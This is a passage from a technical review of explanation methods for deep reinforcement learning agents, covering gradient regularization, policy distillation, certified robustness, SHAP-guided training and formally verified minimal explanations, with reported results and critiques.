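At $\beta=10$, the gradient is very steady, but a single softened unit can shift a score by more than 0.02, the Pong agent's margin. If a researcher replaces the units only to compute the explanation, the map describes a slightly different network. If the softened network also chooses the agent's actions, the developer has to check those actions or train the network further.

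A curvature penalty makes the network smoother by adding the size of its second derivatives to the training loss. A ripple of height $A$ and frequency $k$ has a slope of up to $Ak$ and a curvature of up to $Ak^2$, which are 1 and 100 in the sine example. A steady trend has a slope but no curvature, so the penalty removes fast ripples and leaves broad trends alone. Like the search for the worst perturbation, and for the same reason, the penalty needs smooth units. It can do harm where the task requires a sharp change in action, as when a taxi picks up a passenger.

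### Retraining an agent to have clearer maps

*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* trains a new policy whose gradient maps resemble the blur maps of an existing one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record states from the trained agent's play, and make a blur map for each.
2. Start a new network with random weights.
3. Train the new network to match the old agent's action probabilities, and penalise its gradient at every pixel that the blur map marks as unimportant.

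With both maps scaled so that their highest value is 1, the loss for a state with $N$ pixels is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i:\,M^{\text{blur}}_i\le0.1}M^{\text{grad}}_i+\alpha\,D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

The first term suppresses gradients on unimportant pixels, the second keeps the new agent's behaviour close to the old one's, and $\alpha$ balances the two.

The researchers tested the method on Breakout, simulated highway driving, and a MiniGrid task in which a red agent has to fetch a green object and leave a blue and a yellow one alone. They needed between 1,000 and 10,000 blur maps per task. The new policies performed about as well as the originals, which solved the MiniGrid task every time and averaged 320 points in Breakout.

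They scored the maps only on the MiniGrid task, using 10,000 states. They added up the saliency on the agent and its target, which they assumed to be important, and on the empty tiles, which they assumed to be unimportant. The AUC summarises how well a map separates the two groups, with 1 as the best score:

| Map | Agent and target | Empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original policy | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
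| Integrated gradients, original policy | 67.79 | 232.09 | 0.900 |
| SARFA, original policy | 58.40 | 42.17 | 0.895 |
| Blur, original policy | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| Guided backpropagation, original policy | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 83.05 | 84.76 | 0.991 |
| Gradient, new policy | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

The new policy's gradient map has no saliency on the empty tiles, which is expected because the training penalised saliency there. SmoothGrad did not make the maps cleaner. When applied to guided backpropagation with 20 noisy copies of the input, it more than doubled the saliency on the empty tiles.

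The clearest benefit is speed. In the driving task, a blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds. The camera delivered a frame every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 frames arrived while the program computed one blur map.

The maps may also miss pixels that matter for close decisions. For these maps, the paper defines the gradient saliency of pixel $i$ as

$$\Bigl|\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial s_i}\Bigr|$$

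Suppose the agent gives "up" and "down" a probability of 0.4 each and "stay" 0.2. If a pixel raises the probability of "up" and lowers that of "down" by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the pixel's saliency is zero. The pixel could determine which way the agent moves, but the map would not show this influence and the penalty would not affect it.

A low gradient on the background doesn't prove that the new policy ignores it, because a score can be flat around the current state and still change if someone removes an object. The published examples compare the new policy's gradient maps with the old policy's blur maps. Blur maps of the new policy would show more directly whether it relies on the same objects as the old one.

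The new policies kept more of their performance than the originals under four kinds of attack, in both the MiniGrid and the driving task. Imitation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the penalty. These results show that the policies were more robust, but the researchers didn't test whether the maps themselves stayed the same under noise. They could easily have done this by adding noise to the recorded states and comparing the two policies' maps.

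### Whether robust actions bring stable explanations

Some developers make an agent's actions robust without considering its explanations. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a safeguard to a trained DQN. The agent sees a possibly disturbed state, and the true state lies within a known distance of it. For each action, the program computes a value that the Q-value can't fall below anywhere in that region:

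$$Q_l(s,a)\le\min_{s'\in B(s,\epsilon)}Q(s',a)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q_l$. To compute $Q_l$, the program calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit, layer by layer. If a ReLU could be either on or off within its bounds, the program encloses its output between two straight lines. The limit $\epsilon$ can differ between features, which suits states that mix positions, angles and forces.

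The certificate covers action values, not saliency maps. As the sine example showed, the values can stay almost the same while the gradient reverses.

The safeguard also changes what an explanation has to cover. Suppose the Q-values are 0.62 for "up" and 0.60 for "stay", but the guaranteed values $Q_l$ are 0.40 and 0.55. The original agent moves up and the protected one stays. A saliency map of $Q(s,\text{stay})$ shows what affects the estimate at the observed state, but the protected agent chose by the worst-case values over nearby states, so its explanation should start from $Q_l$.

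Adversarial training could help if it makes the network's gradients smaller. The upper bound on the change in a SmoothGrad map shrinks in proportion to $L$, but halving every gradient also halves the whole map, so relative changes stay the same. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that adversarial training lowers classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed inputs and widens the gaps in accuracy between classes. A developer who trains an agent this way should check its rewards in unperturbed play as well as its explanations.

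### Shapley values as part of training

RSA2C, the algorithm that *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes, uses explanations while the agent is still learning. It computes Shapley values for the critic's estimate of the state's value and turns them into weights for the state features. The actor compares each state with stored earlier ones and treats similar states alike. In simplified form, the weighted distance is

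$$d_w(s,s')=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2}$$

If feature 1 has a weight of 0.9 and feature 2 has a weight of 0.1, two states that differ by 1 in feature 1 are 0.95 apart, while two that differ by 1 in feature 2 are 0.32 apart. The actor therefore reacts more strongly to the feature with the higher attribution.

Unstable attributions would directly disturb learning in this design, but two properties of the algorithm should reduce the problem. It computes Shapley values with a closed formula instead of sampling subsets of features, which removes one source of randomness. The critic also learns faster than the actor, so that the attributions largely settle before the policy changes.

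The paper's theorem bounds the learning gap, meaning how far training falls short, when the states are noisy. One part of this gap comes from imperfect convergence and another from the noise, including the error that disturbed attributions introduce. Like the tests of reward under noise described earlier, the theorem therefore concerns the stability of learning, including how attributions affect it. It does not guarantee that a trained agent's attributions stay close together in nearby states.

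Low attributions may also reinforce themselves. If a feature gets a low attribution early in training, the actor reacts less to it, which could keep the agent from learning that the feature is useful. Training several agents with different seeds and comparing the weights would show whether this happens.

### Proving that some features were enough

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, replace scores with a guarantee. Their explanation of an action $a$ in state $s$ is a set of features $E$ such that

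$$\text{for all permitted states }x:\quad\bigl(x_i=s_i\text{ for every }i\in E\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(x)=a$$

An explanation consisting of a set of features $E$ is valid if fixing the values of those features guarantees the same action, whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. A verification program checks this by searching for a state in which the features in $E$ are unchanged but the action differs. If it proves that no such state exists, the explanation is valid.

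The set of all features is always valid, so the aim is to find a small valid set. A simple search starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee. The result is minimal, so no remaining feature can be left out.

Several minimal sets of features can explain the same state. In a small example network with three features, Bassan and colleagues find that features 1 and 2 together guarantee the output, and so does feature 3 alone. A search that tries to remove feature 3 first ends with features 1 and 2, while one that tries to remove feature 1 first ends with feature 3. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only one could get a false impression of what the output depends on. Searching for the smallest set leaves fewer possible explanations, but several sets can still tie for smallest.

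An explanation for a sequence of actions is one set of features per time step. The method uses rules about how each state leads to the next. For example, if feature 3 never changes during play, fixing it in the first step also fixes it in every later step, so the explanation needs to list it only once.

Bassan and colleagues compared four ways to find such explanations. The direct method joins $k$ copies of the network, one for each step, into one large network. The independent search explains each step separately and ignores the rules that connect them. The incremental search works forwards through the steps and needs only one copy of the network per query. The reverse search first looks for sets of features that could change an action if altered. Every valid explanation must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, so the smallest collection of features that does so is the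 smallest explanation.

They tested the methods on agents that move through a grid and on agents that steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The grid agents had 8 inputs per state and two hidden layers of 8 units. The robot agents had 9 inputs, mostly distance readings, and two hidden layers of 32 units. The 200 recorded runs were between 6 and 14 steps long, and the researchers also explained every shorter run from the same start. Each search could take up to three hours per step. The averages cover only the searches that finished:

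| Search | Grid: time | Grid: features | Grid: finished | TurtleBot: time | TurtleBot: features | TurtleBot: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, direct | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Each step separately | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Smallest, direct | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
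| Smallest, incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| Smallest, reverse | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The reverse search is the most practical way to find the smallest explanation. In one eight-step run on the grid, 5 of the 64 feature values are enough to guarantee the whole path. These values are part of the agent's starting location and one sensor reading from the sixth step.

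On the grid, the largest set from the direct search for the smallest explanation had 32 features, while the largest from the reverse search had 16. These sizes are hard to reconcile, because both methods should find the true minimum and the reverse search failed to finish in only about three of the 931 cases.

The guarantee also depends on the rules that connect the states. For the TurtleBot, the researchers considered only runs in which every step except perhaps the last was a turn on the spot. A 30-degree turn shifts each distance reading to the neighbouring sensor. Real sensors are noisy, and driving forward changes the readings in a more complicated way, so the proofs don't necessarily apply to a robot in use.

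Bassan and colleagues also used LIME and Shapley values to select as many features as the smallest proven explanation contained, and checked whether those features were enough to guarantee the actions. For single steps on the grid, 15 per cent of the LIME sets and 2 per cent of the Shapley sets passed. For the TurtleBot, 20 and 23 per cent did. For runs of six or more steps, none passed. The test is strict because a set this small fails if even one feature is wrong. LIME and Shapley values also estimate how much features contribute, not whether they guarantee the action. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the top few features as a complete explanation.

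### How stable a proven explanation is

A valid set can stop being valid after a tiny change in the state. This can happen, again, with the agent that moves up only when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both positive. At (−0.01, −1), fixing either feature guarantees that the agent stays. At (0.01, −1), it still stays, but only fixing $s_2$ guarantees this. An explanation that named only $s_1$ at the first state is therefore wrong at the second, although $s_1$ has changed by just 0.02.

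One remedy is to let the fixed features vary a little as well. If the guarantee has to hold whenever each of them is within 0.02 of its current value, $s_1$ no longer qualifies at (−0.01, −1), and the explanation has to include $s_2$. A set that is valid with a tolerance of 0.02 remains valid with a tolerance of 0.01 after any step that moves each feature by at most 0.01. However, the sets may need more features, and some states close to a change of action may have no valid set.

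Comparing the sets that the search returns for two neighbouring states is a poor test of stability, because several sets can be valid and the search may pick a different one even though the old one still works. A better test is to use the verification program to check whether the old set is sufficient in the new state, which takes a single query for a single-step explanation.

Proven explanations are defined only by the agent's actions, so they remain valid after a weight change if the agent still acts the same way in every permitted state. The two cart agents with very different gradients both push right when $s_1$ is positive, so $s_1$ alone is the minimal explanation for both. Adding the same amount to every Q-value also has no effect. The 82 taxi networks acted identically only in the states that the taxi could reach, so their proven explanations could differ if the unfixed features were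 allowed to take values outside those states. If a weight change alters some actions, the old proof no longer applies and the program has to check the set again.

Size is the main obstacle, because verifying a neural network is NP-complete and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An Atari agent that takes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input has 28,224 inputs, so removing features one at a time would take 28,224 queries for a single state. At one second per query, that would be about eight hours, and each query would be far harder than those for the small grid agents. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists safety, robustness and reachability among the properties that verifiers can prove for trained policies, and notes that these proofs are becoming harder as policies grow.

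Later work on classifiers tries to reduce the computation required. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) searches for minimal sufficient explanations by abstraction and refinement, starting with a simplified network and adding detail where necessary. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results between queries that differ only in which features they fix. If the program has ruled out a combination of unit states with few features fixed, it can also rule it out with more fixed. The paper applies this to images of traffic signs, with a time limit on the search. The same idea should suit agents, because their neighbouring states also produce similar queries. However, changing the fixed values can invalidate earlier conclusions, so the program would have to check which ones still hold.
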